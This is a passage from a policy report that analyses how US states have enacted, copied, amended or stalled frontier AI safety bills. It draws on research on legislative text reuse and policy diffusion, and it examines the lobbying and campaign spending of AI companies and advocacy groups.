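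A veto differs from this kind of failure. The welfare policies had been in force long enough to produce bad results, while SB 1047 never took effect. As Shipan and Volden put it, "policymakers cannot learn about policies that have not yet been tried". Other states could not learn from Newsom's veto whether audits catch dangerous practices or whether a shutdown requirement can work, though they did learn which companies would fight the bill, what arguments those companies would use, and how one governor would respond.

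Political information like this is less useful for forecasting bills in other states. The veto revealed Newsom's preferences, which matter much more for a second bill in California than for a bill in Illinois, where a different governor decides. Alex Bores kept the ban on risky releases in his New York bill despite the veto. A forecaster who lowered the odds of every SB 1047 provision in every state because of the veto would have been too pessimistic about audits in Illinois.

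Volden's result may become useful once the laws have a track record. If Illinois's audits, due to start in 2028, turn out to be expensive and uninformative, states with professional legislatures and politics similar to Illinois's should be the first to avoid requiring them. States with very different politics, or with part-time legislators and few staff, would be less likely to respond to the evidence.

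### Measuring copied text

Researchers can trace provisions more directly by comparing the wording of bills. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, searched about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, including bills that never became law. They used the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to match genetic sequences. Their method works in four steps:

1. For each bill, a search engine finds the 500 bills with the most similar language, because comparing every possible pair would take too long.
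2. The algorithm looks for the best-matching passage in each pair. It adds points for matching words and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, so a copied passage still scores well if someone has changed a few words.
3. The researchers compare the matched passage with 1,000 random matches to see how common its language is.
4. They reduce the score if the language is common, because phrases such as "is amended by adding a new section" appear in bills on every subject. A raw score of 100 falls to 40 if the passage's average similarity to the random matches is 0.6.

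Most bills have little in common. Of roughly 225 million pairs, the median score was 18, and only about 1.3 million pairs, or 0.6 percent, scored above 100. To test the scores, Linder and colleagues used lists of bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had grouped by subject. Pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to be on the same list, but most pairs on the same list scored lower. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills are connected, but a low score is only weak evidence that they aren't, because the algorithm misses ideas that a drafter has completely reworded. Computer scientists have since built tools that compare the meaning of sections instead of their exact words.

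Linder and colleagues also found that Republican legislators' bills resemble each other across states more closely than Democratic legislators' bills do. The close copying among three Democratic states on frontier AI is unusual by that standard.

Text matching is also useful for forecasting individual provisions, because provisions can move between bills and a forecaster who follows only one bill can miss them. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* describes a study that compared the wording of each section of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health care law, with other bills to find where the section came from. The bill that became the act began as seven pages on mortgage assistance for military personnel and grew to 900 pages.

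The same approach works on a small scale without special software. For example, the wording of Illinois's audit clause links it to the first version of New York's RAISE Act.

### How laws change as they spread

States rarely copy a law without changing it. Political scientists call these changes reinvention, and they have disagreed since the 1980s about whether later versions of a law tend to be stronger or weaker. Jill Clark argued in 1985 that they should be weaker, because later adopters are less willing to depart from the status quo. In a 1991 study of living-will laws, which let people refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance, Henry Glick and Scott Hays argued that laws become more comprehensive as later states learn from earlier ones and add to them. Christopher Mooney and Mei-Hsien Lee reached a similar conclusion about abortion laws. Hays later found that states with a greater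 need for a policy tended to adopt less comprehensive versions than the first states to adopt it.

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) review this debate but focus on why some states rewrite a law while others copy it almost word for word. They collected nearly 400 enacted bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They compared how often each word appeared in a new law and in the earlier ones, and scored the closest match from 0 to 100.

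One example from the research is a law that lets parents leave a newborn safely with the authorities. Indiana's 2000 version had a similarity score of 71 against the 1999 Texas law. Indiana copied passages directly, but it set a lower age limit for the infants and protected the identity of the person who left the child. Both changes affect who can use the law, so a high similarity score can hide the differences that matter most. New York similarly kept SB 1047's 72-hour deadline but changed what counts as an incident.

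Hansen and colleagues found that more professional legislatures copied less. Their model predicts a similarity score about 21 points lower in California, which has the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, which has the least. With another index of professionalism, the gap is 14 points. Staff budgets seem to be the main reason, though the evidence is not conclusive. Legislators with few staff have less time to adapt a text or check it. Missouri Governor Jay Nixon vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an interest group's model bill.

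The frontier AI laws don't follow this pattern closely. New York and Illinois both have well-resourced legislatures, yet they copied long passages from California. One likely reason is that the same few companies have to comply in every state, which makes uniform wording useful even to states that can draft their own. If the pattern holds for later adopters, a smaller state with a part-time legislature would copy even more of an existing law. Its text would then be easier to predict, if the forecaster knows which state's law it will start from.

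Other research supports treating adoption and content as separate decisions. According to Hansen and colleagues, a study by Sanya Carley and others found that the factors that lead a state to adopt a policy differ from those that lead it to alter one. A forecast for a single provision can estimate the two separately. Suppose a Democratic-led state has a 9 percent chance of passing a frontier AI law in a given year, and a one-in-three chance of including audits if it does, since one of the three existing laws has them. Its chance of enacting an audit requirement that year is then about 3 percent. The one-in-three estimate is much less reliable than the 9 percent, because it comes from three closely related laws instead of hundreds of policies.

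### Washington's privacy bill

A bill's text can spread widely even if the state where it was written never enacts it. In 2019 State Senator Reuven Carlyle introduced the Washington Privacy Act, a general bill on how companies use personal data. It would have let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of having it sold or used for targeted advertising. It would also have required companies to assess the risks of sensitive uses. The state Senate passed versions of the bill nearly unanimously in 2019, 2020 and 2021, but the two houses never agreed on a final text.

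The main dispute was over enforcement, because many House members wanted to let residents sue companies, while the Senate wanted to leave enforcement to the attorney general. Virginia's legislature reused much of the Washington bill's structure and wording, gave enforcement to the attorney general alone, and passed its Consumer Data Protection Act in early 2021. Governor Ralph Northam signed it that March. Colorado and Connecticut soon passed laws built on a similar framework, and Utah and Iowa adopted milder versions.

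The provision that blocked the bill in Washington was therefore not a major obstacle in Virginia, where legislators chose one side of the dispute. A forecaster who took Washington's repeated failures as a rejection of the whole text would not have predicted that nearly everything else in it would spread. Unlike SB 1047, though, Washington's bill died in a disagreement between the two houses, so sponsors elsewhere did not have to explain why they were reviving a bill that a governor had publicly rejected.

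A dataset of enacted laws would list Virginia as an early adopter and Washington as a non-adopter, although Washington had supplied much of the text. It would also show the framework spreading from Democratic-led Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut to Republican-led Utah and Iowa within about two years. Party control would have been a poor predictor of which states adopted it next, perhaps because states could adopt the same framework while choosing how strict to make it.

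## Where have frontier AI bills been introduced but not passed?

Since January 2025, legislators have introduced frontier AI bills in at least five states that have no frontier AI law: Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Republicans sponsored at least three of these bills. None had become law by early December 2026, although the Massachusetts Senate had passed one and was negotiating with the House.

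A forecaster who studies only the laws of California, New York and Illinois would miss the bills that didn't pass and couldn't estimate how often such bills succeed. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, reports that 2026 bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah would have required companies to publish a child protection plan. None of the three laws includes this requirement.

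Counting introductions alone would be misleading, because legislators can file bills with little effort. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025. MultiState explains that most state bills stall without a formal rejection.

At least one tracker's map suggests that New Jersey has also enacted a frontier AI law. This is probably a mistake, because AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a think-tank review, lists only California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut is harder to classify because it protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but has not enacted the other provisions of such a law.

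| Bill | Party control of the state | Main differences from California's SB 53 | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Divided | Yearly audits, thresholds based on training cost | Approved by one House committee, then sent to another |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 and its 2026 successor | Democratic | Outside tests of models every 120 days, yearly compliance reviews | Passed the Senate, in negotiation with the House |
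| Nebraska LB 1083 | Republican governor, officially nonpartisan legislature | Child protection plan, duties for large chatbot providers | Committee hearing and priority status |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Republican | Child protection plan | Introduced |
| Utah HB 286 | Republican | Child protection plan, broader incident reports | Approved by a House committee, stalled on the floor |

### Michigan

Republican State Representative Sarah Lightner introduced House Bill 4668 in Michigan on June 24, 2025, twelve days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025) noted many similarities between the two bills. But the Michigan bill also included yearly audits and whistleblower protections, which New York's legislators had just removed from the RAISE Act. Illinois's HB 3506, a stalled bill from earlier that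 year, had both, so Lightner may have drawn on it as well as the RAISE Act.

The bill defined its scope by cost alone. According to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), it covered developers that had trained at least one model with $5 million of computing power and had spent $100 million on such computing in the past year. It would have covered a company that trained twenty models in a year for $5 million each, but not a company with a single $20 million model. None of the twenty models would have met SB 1047's threshold.

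The auditor in Lightner's Michigan bill would have checked whether a developer followed its safety protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge. Three weeks after she introduced the bill, legislators added an audit clause with the same two tests to California's SB 53, but it stayed in the bill only briefly. The Michigan bill also allowed fines of up to $1 million for violating its protocol and audit rules, but only $500 for retaliating against a whistleblower.

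The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on September 11, 2025, but the House sent it to another committee a week later, according to Legiplex. *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach*, published by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, predicted that the bill would drive AI development out of the state. It is unclear whether such opposition stopped the bill or House leaders had other priorities. By June 2026, CSIS considered the bill far from final approval.

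### Massachusetts

Massachusetts State Senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat, filed a frontier AI bill in January 2025. That October, a legislative committee replaced it with S. 2630 and sent it to the Senate's budget committee, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025). Botero and Zweifel-Keegan say the new text reproduces California's law. S. 2630 left the use of outside evaluators optional and proposed a fund to support AI businesses.

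The bill then became much stricter. In July 2026 the Senate added a frontier AI chapter to a large economic development bill, which it passed just after midnight on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). On July 23, senators were still proposing changes to the chapter, including published risk reports, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

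The Senate's version would require independent reviews of frontier models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, with public results (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The state could not use the results to halt development. A separate yearly review would check compliance, much like the Illinois audit. Unlike the Illinois auditors, the Massachusetts evaluators would judge a model's dangers independently of the developer's own standards.

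The Massachusetts House passed its economic development bill 148–2 on July 8 without any frontier AI provisions. Six legislators, including Finegold, have been negotiating a joint text since July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, did not include the AI rules in her original proposal. AI companies are divided over the rules.

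The negotiators have until January 5, 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills die. July 31 was the main deadline in earlier sessions, but new rules let legislators hold formal votes on negotiated bills after that date (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). On December 3, the House's chief budget negotiator said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation. A forecast for the AI provisions therefore has to combine the chance that the two houses agree on any economic development bill in time with the chance that the House accepts the AI provisions as part of it.

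### Nebraska and Tennessee

Nebraska State Senator Tanya Storer, a Republican in an officially nonpartisan legislature, introduced LB 1083 in January 2026. It covered companies that met the same compute and revenue thresholds as in California's law and, according to a summary from the Nebraska Legislature, chatbot providers with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States. Companies in either group would have had to publish a combined "public safety and child protection plan". Illinois's HB 4705 used the same phrase, which suggests that the two bills had a common source.

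CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that combining catastrophic risks and children's safety in one bill was a mistake because they need different kinds of rules. It preferred LB 1185, a lighter bill on chatbots.

Storer's bill had a hearing on February 9, and on February 19 she made it her priority bill, which improves a bill's chance of debate. The legislature indefinitely postponed it on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083*. Nebraska's governor signed a package containing a chatbot law on April 14, according to Ungovr. The law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and includes protections for minors.

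The child protection plan may have helped LB 1083 attract supporters who cared little about catastrophic risk. But it also meant legislators could act on children's safety through a simpler bill and drop the frontier provisions. Tennessee's HB 1898 had a similar plan and also failed to become law, but it drew much less coverage and so adds little evidence about why such bills fail.

### Utah and the White House

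State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, sponsored Utah's HB 286, borrowing provisions from other states. In the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the compute threshold, revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for incident reports match California's. The maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million match New York's amended law.

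The main addition by Fiefia, a Republican, was the child protection plan, which would have applied to large frontier developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. His bill would also have required large developers to report any theft of a model's weights. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and the three enacted laws all attach conditions to this duty, so Fiefia's bill was stricter on this point.

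On January 27, 2026, a House committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The White House opposed it on February 12 in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but giving no legal argument. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia not to proceed. According to a source familiar with the talks, they offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

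The House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means postponing a floor vote, and the vote never took place. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places this days after the memo. But the bill tracker of the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, appears to date the last floor action to February 5, a week before the memo. If that is right, the memo can't have caused the postponement, though the earlier conversations might have. The memo may still have discouraged House leaders from bringing the bill back. They returned it to the Rules Committee on March 3, and three days later it was among the bills that had not passed. It never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that it had died there.

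A sponsor can learn much less from such a memo than from a veto message. In his veto messages, Newsom named restrictions that sponsors could narrow, but the White House rejected any version of HB 286, so Fiefia could not win its support by amending the bill. His next bill may therefore be similar, and its chances will depend mainly on whether the White House pressure continues.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order had named only Colorado, a Democratic state, as an example of bad AI regulation. The Utah memo showed that the administration would also intervene in a Republican state, and before a bill had passed. This kind of pressure probably works better on legislators from the president's own party. New York and Illinois, both controlled by Democrats, completed their frontier laws after the order. Legislators in Virginia, which Democrats also controlled, shelved AI bills partly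 because the state stood to lose federal broadband money. A memo with no money or lawsuit behind it would have been less likely to sway Virginia's legislators.

After the dispute, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he is now a senator-elect. He said he would keep working on the same issues in the Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, has moved closer to Fiefia's position. In September Cox called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports as part of a national framework, according to Gehrke's *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (2026).

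### Does party control decide which bills pass?

The party pattern in the hazard model fits the enacted frontier laws but not the introduced bills. Republicans in Michigan, Nebraska and Utah proposed bills similar to those of Democrats in California, New York and Illinois, and the Utah committee approved its bill with no votes against. In Republican states, frontier bills seem to stall after they are introduced.

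Three states have enacted frontier AI laws of this kind, and the five in the table have had bills. Democrats fully controlled four of these eight states, including all three that enacted laws. If three of the eight were picked at random, the chance that all three would be Democratic is 4 in 56, or about 7 percent. If Massachusetts also enacts its provisions, the chance of all four being Democratic falls to 1 in 70.

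These calculations make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat the states as independent, but New York and Illinois copied California. Besides party, the four Democratic states also differ from most of the others in having larger technology industries and more professional legislatures. Utah's legislature had less than seven weeks to consider HB 286, so even a short delay could keep it from passing.

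The Democratic states have also had more time. Newsom vetoed California's first frontier bill, and Illinois's first one failed. New York enacted its first, but only after Governor Hochul had most of it rewritten. The outcome in Massachusetts is still open. Leaving Massachusetts out, Democratic states enacted one of their three first bills and the other states enacted none of their four, a difference that could easily be chance.

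A single failed year is also weak evidence against later adoption, since the hazard model, based on party control alone, gives a Republican state only about a 3 percent chance of adoption each year and a Democratic state about 9 percent. The 3 percent is probably too low for a state where someone has already introduced a bill. Laplace's rule gives 17 percent after no successes in four attempts, but this is probably too high, because the rule starts from an even chance of success. A reasonable estimate for Utah in 2027 is between 3 and 17 percent, and it should rise if Fiefia files a bill and the White House doesn't intervene.

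### How bills stall and whether they can return

Death in committee is the weakest evidence of a bill's prospects, because legislative leaders don't have to explain their decision or hold a recorded vote. The sponsor's later behavior is a better guide. In Nebraska, Storer proposed a between-session study of what the state should do about AI's risks to public safety, according to Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*. This makes a new bill more likely, though not necessarily one with the same provisions. A committee can also drop one bill because its members prefer another. Illinois's HB 4705 stalled in March 2026, a few months before SB 315 became law.

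When a bill passes one house, its sponsors have majority support there and a strong reason to try again. But they have to overcome the other house's objections, which the sponsors of Washington's privacy bill never did. If the Massachusetts negotiations fail, Finegold's provisions will probably return, and a forecaster should look for signs that House leaders have changed their minds.

When outside pressure stops a bill before a vote, it may never become clear whether the legislature supported it. The Utah House might have passed HB 286 easily, or its leaders might have welcomed an excuse to avoid a vote. House Speaker Mike Schultz said lawmakers would keep studying the bill and that he understood the administration's concerns. Sponsors of such bills are likely to try again if they remain in office, as Fiefia will, but their success depends partly on people outside the state.

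A governor can sometimes revive a stalled bill by calling a special session. In 2026 Florida's Senate passed a broad AI bill, though not one on frontier models, and the House let it stall. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) reported that Governor Ron DeSantis then put the bill on the agenda of a special session.

More than half the states have two-year sessions in which bills carry over from the first year into the second, according to MultiState. The current sessions in Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska and Tennessee began in 2025, so their bills can't carry over into 2027. Utah's bill is also dead. Virginia's cycle is different, so its legislators could postpone AI bills from 2026 to 2027. Because Michigan's HB 4668 can't pass in 2027, a more useful question for forecasters is whether the state will enact an audit requirement in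 any bill.

The same calendar affects how long a new bill has to pass. Nebraska's LB 1083 had three months because Storer introduced it in the second year of a session. Finegold filed his bill at the start of one, so he had almost two years to revise it and find a larger bill to include it in. Frontier AI bills filed in these states in early 2027 will have more time than those filed in 2026, so a forecast that covers only 2027 could count a bill as a failure while it is still pending.

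## How do AI companies influence which provisions survive?

AI companies seem to have influenced frontier AI laws mainly by lobbying governors and by supporting one state's law as the model for the next. Their campaign spending has drawn more attention, but there is little sign so far that it changed any provision.

### Where each side stood

OpenAI has changed its position the most. It opposed SB 1047, and its lobbyists were among those who urged Newsom to veto it, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. In March 2025 the company asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws (displace them with federal law) because the state laws risked "bogging down innovation", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reported. It later supported SB 53, but only once the bill was fairly sure to pass,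 according to Gizmodo. In May 2026 it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, including the yearly audits. It called the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Anthropic has usually accepted more regulation than its competitors. In 2024 it asked for amendments to SB 1047. After Wiener made many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In February 2026 Anthropic listed transparency as a priority and opposed federal preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. By July, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient". It said it had supported the states' new transparency laws but now also wanted independent evaluations and a way for governments to slow or block the release of dangerous models.

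Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Meta has since put much of its effort into state elections to counter what it regards as a flood of burdensome AI bills. Trade associations won only some of the cuts they sought in SB 53.

On the other side, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047. Nathan Calvin worked there at the time. He is now general counsel of Encode AI, another safety group, and has worked on the later state bills. According to MultiState, safety advocates pushed for third-party audits in California and New York before succeeding in Illinois.

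### Removing provisions through the governor

Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53. He said the company had also weakened New York's RAISE Act, largely by pressing Governor Hochul to align the bill with California's law. That alignment removed New York's ban on risky releases.

OpenAI describes its methods similarly. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said the company had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors, whom he called "incredibly important". He said Newsom and Hochul were sensitive to the danger that their states would lose some of the AI economy if a law were too strict. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

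Both sources may be biased, since Calvin is a critic whom OpenAI subpoenaed over his work on SB 53, and a lobbyist has reason to exaggerate his own success. But they agree on the route and direction of OpenAI's influence, which makes the general claim fairly credible. Neither linked the company to the removal of a particular provision. In California, the legislature cut the audits from SB 53 before the bill reached Newsom, and the committee's analysis attributed the cuts to opposition concerns in general.

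### Offering a different text

A company can also offer legislators an alternative. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency framework for frontier AI that would have required only the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to summarize their safety tests when they released a new model. The proposal would also have protected whistleblowers, but it left out SB 1047's release ban and shutdown requirement.

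The main duties that Wiener added to SB 53 were very similar to those Anthropic had publicly proposed one day earlier. He can't have drafted them from the published proposal in that time. Anthropic may have shared its ideas with him earlier, or both may have drawn on the governor's expert report, which had come out three weeks before. The similarity shows that Anthropic and Wiener wanted much the same law, but not that either copied the other.

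OpenAI backed its own substitute bill in Illinois, SB 3444. A member of its global affairs team testified for the bill in April 2026, according to PPC Land. SB 3444 would have required developers to publish a safety plan and a transparency report, and would have shielded them from liability for mass-casualty disasters. Anthropic lobbied against it and backed a rival bill, SB 3261. Anthropic's head of state government relations called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card". According to Fortune (2026), SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

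Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and a large company's support was not enough to get it adopted. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which includes text from the California and New York laws.

A substitute bill can still help its backers if it draws support away from a stricter one. Issue One (2023), a group that campaigns for political reform, studied data privacy laws in seven states and documented how technology companies gave legislators draft text and "technical" amendments, then promoted many milder competing bills when stronger proposals emerged. SB 3444 may have been an attempt to draw support away in this way, or OpenAI may simply have wanted the liability shield.

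### Making one law the template

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that together act as a national standard that Congress can later adopt. He told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate frontier AI anyway, and that the only question for the company was "what kind" of rules they would pass.

He said the plan was explicitly modeled on the technology industry's success with state privacy laws. Two consumer groups quoted by LexisNexis (2025) said that most of the 19 state privacy laws passed by June 2025 closely followed a model first drafted by companies such as Amazon. One of the groups, the privacy organization EPIC, gave eight of the 19 laws a failing grade and none an A (EPIC, *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning*, 2025). EPIC campaigns for stricter laws, so its grades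 reflect its own standards.

Privacy advocates' main complaint was that most of these laws did not let people sue companies. The three frontier AI laws don't allow private lawsuits either and leave enforcement to public officials.

Pressure to match another state's law can limit how strict a bill is, even if nobody argues against a particular provision. Once California had enacted SB 53, a company could tell Hochul that it accepted the California rules and that any additions would create a patchwork of state laws. Legislators who wanted more had to justify each difference from a text that a major developer had already accepted. Companies that make this argument are partly sincere, because different definitions and deadlines in each state do raise costs without necessarily improving safety.

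Illinois's audit requirement is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies are trying to hold every state to California's level. Calvin said he would have expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits, but OpenAI endorsed the bill. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, praised the audits in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. She called the law a "playbook" for other states and Congress.

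Nine days after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, named three elements that states should share: a public safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. OpenAI had thus made audits part of the template rather than an optional extra. Lehane also warned states against "policy creep" and advised them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. The following week, the Massachusetts Senate voted for its 120-day reviews of catastrophic risks, which are similar to the reviews he had advised against.

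### Funding campaigns

Companies, executives and investors have put much of their money into super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. The main figures for 2025 and 2026 are:

- **Leading the Future:** This network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, and the total had passed $140 million by April, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor.
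- **Public First Action:** This nonprofit supports stronger safeguards and has ties to three super PACs. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million in total, on condition that it not use the money to influence elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network.
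- **Meta:** The company put $65 million into two super PACs for state races, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). By May, super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

These sums overlap in time and purpose, so adding them would be misleading. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI developers and a few of their executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated groups. The center favors stricter limits on political money.

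Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the groups spent $79 million on 68 races for Congress. They spent the most on the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower total for this race of $21.3 million, or 42 percent of the two networks' spending on all primaries.

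Bores lost, but his loss is weak evidence that money can defeat a sponsor, because his supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In Utah, the Republican sponsor of a frontier AI bill won his primary that month by a wide margin.

The campaign against Bores also came too late to change his bill. Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026. In May, Politico put Leading the Future's spending against him at "well over $1 million", so the group spent most of the $8.1 million after the text was settled. That spending can only have been meant to keep him out of Congress or to discourage other sponsors. Discouragement would be hard to observe, because a legislator who decides not to file a bill leaves no record.

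Spending on state races could affect provisions more directly, because state legislators write them. Brian Baker, who runs one of Meta's super PACs, said the country needed state legislators "who will champion our tech future", according to Quartz. The legislators elected in November 2026 will cast their first votes on AI bills in 2027, so it is too early to tell whether this money affected their positions. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

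### Research on business-written bills

Political scientists have studied a more direct kind of influence, in which interest groups write model bills for legislators to introduce. Much of this research is about the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where state legislators, mostly Republicans, draft such bills with companies.

Hertel-Fernandez, in *Who Passes Business’s “Model Bills”?* (2014), argued that legislators use these bills when they lack the time and staff to write their own. The evidence came from a leaked ALEC document, which listed 231 state laws from 1995 that were based on its models, and from a survey of state legislators in the same year. A statistical model of 49 states then estimated how many ALEC bills a state would enact if its legislature had certain characteristics:

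| Characteristic | At one extreme | At the other |
|---|---|---|
| Time legislators spend on policy | 14 laws (least time) | 2 laws (most time) |
| Ideology | 8 laws (most conservative) | 3 laws (most liberal) |

For comparison, the median state enacted three laws. In the most conservative state, having the least professional legislature instead of the most professional added 11 laws. In the most liberal state, it added three, which could have been due to chance.

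Evidence is mixed on which legislators introduce ALEC bills. Hertel-Fernandez found that junior members were more likely to do so, while a study by Mary Kroeger found that more experienced members were.

For *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin collected nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group and trained a classifier to find state bills with the same language or ideas. Among bills from 1995 to 2013, it identified 10,370 that were introduced (0.8 percent of all introduced bills) and 1,573 that were enacted (0.7 percent of all enacted bills).

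About 15 percent of the business-derived bills became law. They did not succeed more often than other bills, since their share of enacted bills was no higher than their share of introduced ones. The group may still have had influence, because its proposals may have been more controversial than average, and a weak bill that becomes law can matter more than several that fail.

Text comparison can also show whether a state copied an interest group or another state. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) studied state laws that limit insurance coverage for abortion and state laws that set "stand your ground" self-defense rules. It used cosine similarity, which compares word frequencies much like the method in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, but with scores from 0 to 1. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defense law scored 0.948 against ALEC's model bill.

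They then linked each law to the text it most resembled. For both subjects, the interest group's model bill was the most central text in the network. But they chose subjects on which groups were known to have promoted model bills, so the study can't show how common this is.

ALEC's self-defense model followed a similar law that Florida had enacted in 2005. OpenAI's use of California's law is closer to this than to writing a bill from scratch, because both organizations promoted text that one state had already adopted. A forecaster trying to predict the next state's text should therefore check which enacted laws companies recommend, as well as what they have drafted themselves.

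The research fits frontier AI less well in other respects. ALEC has had the most success in conservative states whose legislators have little time for policy, while the three frontier AI laws come from Democratic states with well-staffed legislatures. Text supplied by companies is likely to matter more if a Republican state with a part-time legislature takes up frontier AI.

### Do legislatures enact what companies already do?

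Provisions might survive because the companies that have to comply already follow them. This explanation fits safety frameworks well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Meta followed in early 2025. Leading developers also usually published safety information with a new model, though not always on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety report. A legal duty makes such delays riskier and prevents companies from quietly dropping the practice.

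| Provision | Practice of leading developers before 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Common | Enacted in all three states |
| Report on each new model | Common, but not always prompt | Enacted in all three states |
| Incident reports to the state | No regular practice | Enacted in all three states |
| No release at unreasonable risk | Some companies had set their own limits | Enacted in none |
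| Yearly third-party audit of compliance | Rare | Enacted in Illinois |

The other rows fit less well. Incident reports to a state were new, yet every state adopted them. No state kept the release ban, although it had some basis in existing practice. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised in their early frameworks to hold back models above certain levels of risk until safeguards were in place.

The important difference may be who sets the standard for acceptable risk. A company that writes its own framework sets that standard and can revise it, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have decided after a disaster that the company had judged wrongly. The enacted laws mostly let the company set the standard but require it to publish the standard and follow it.

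Illinois's audit requirement is consistent with this explanation, even though few companies had commissioned anything similar. Anthropic's policy was unusual because it had included a yearly outside review of the company's compliance since October 2024. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has substantially followed its own framework, so the company still chooses what the auditor measures. The requirement also doesn't start until 2028, which gives companies time to prepare and auditors time to develop expertise.

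Companies seem to accept provisions more readily when they can set the standards themselves. Incident reports are a partial exception because the state defines what counts as an incident, but legislators made that definition narrow, which may explain why companies accepted it. This explanation comes from the same few laws it is meant to explain, so it needs to be tested on a new case, and Massachusetts could provide one. Under its Senate's bill, outside evaluators would judge how dangerous a model is without relying on the developer's standards. If companies oppose this much more strongly than the bill's yearly compliance review, that would support the explanation.

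### Why companies support these laws

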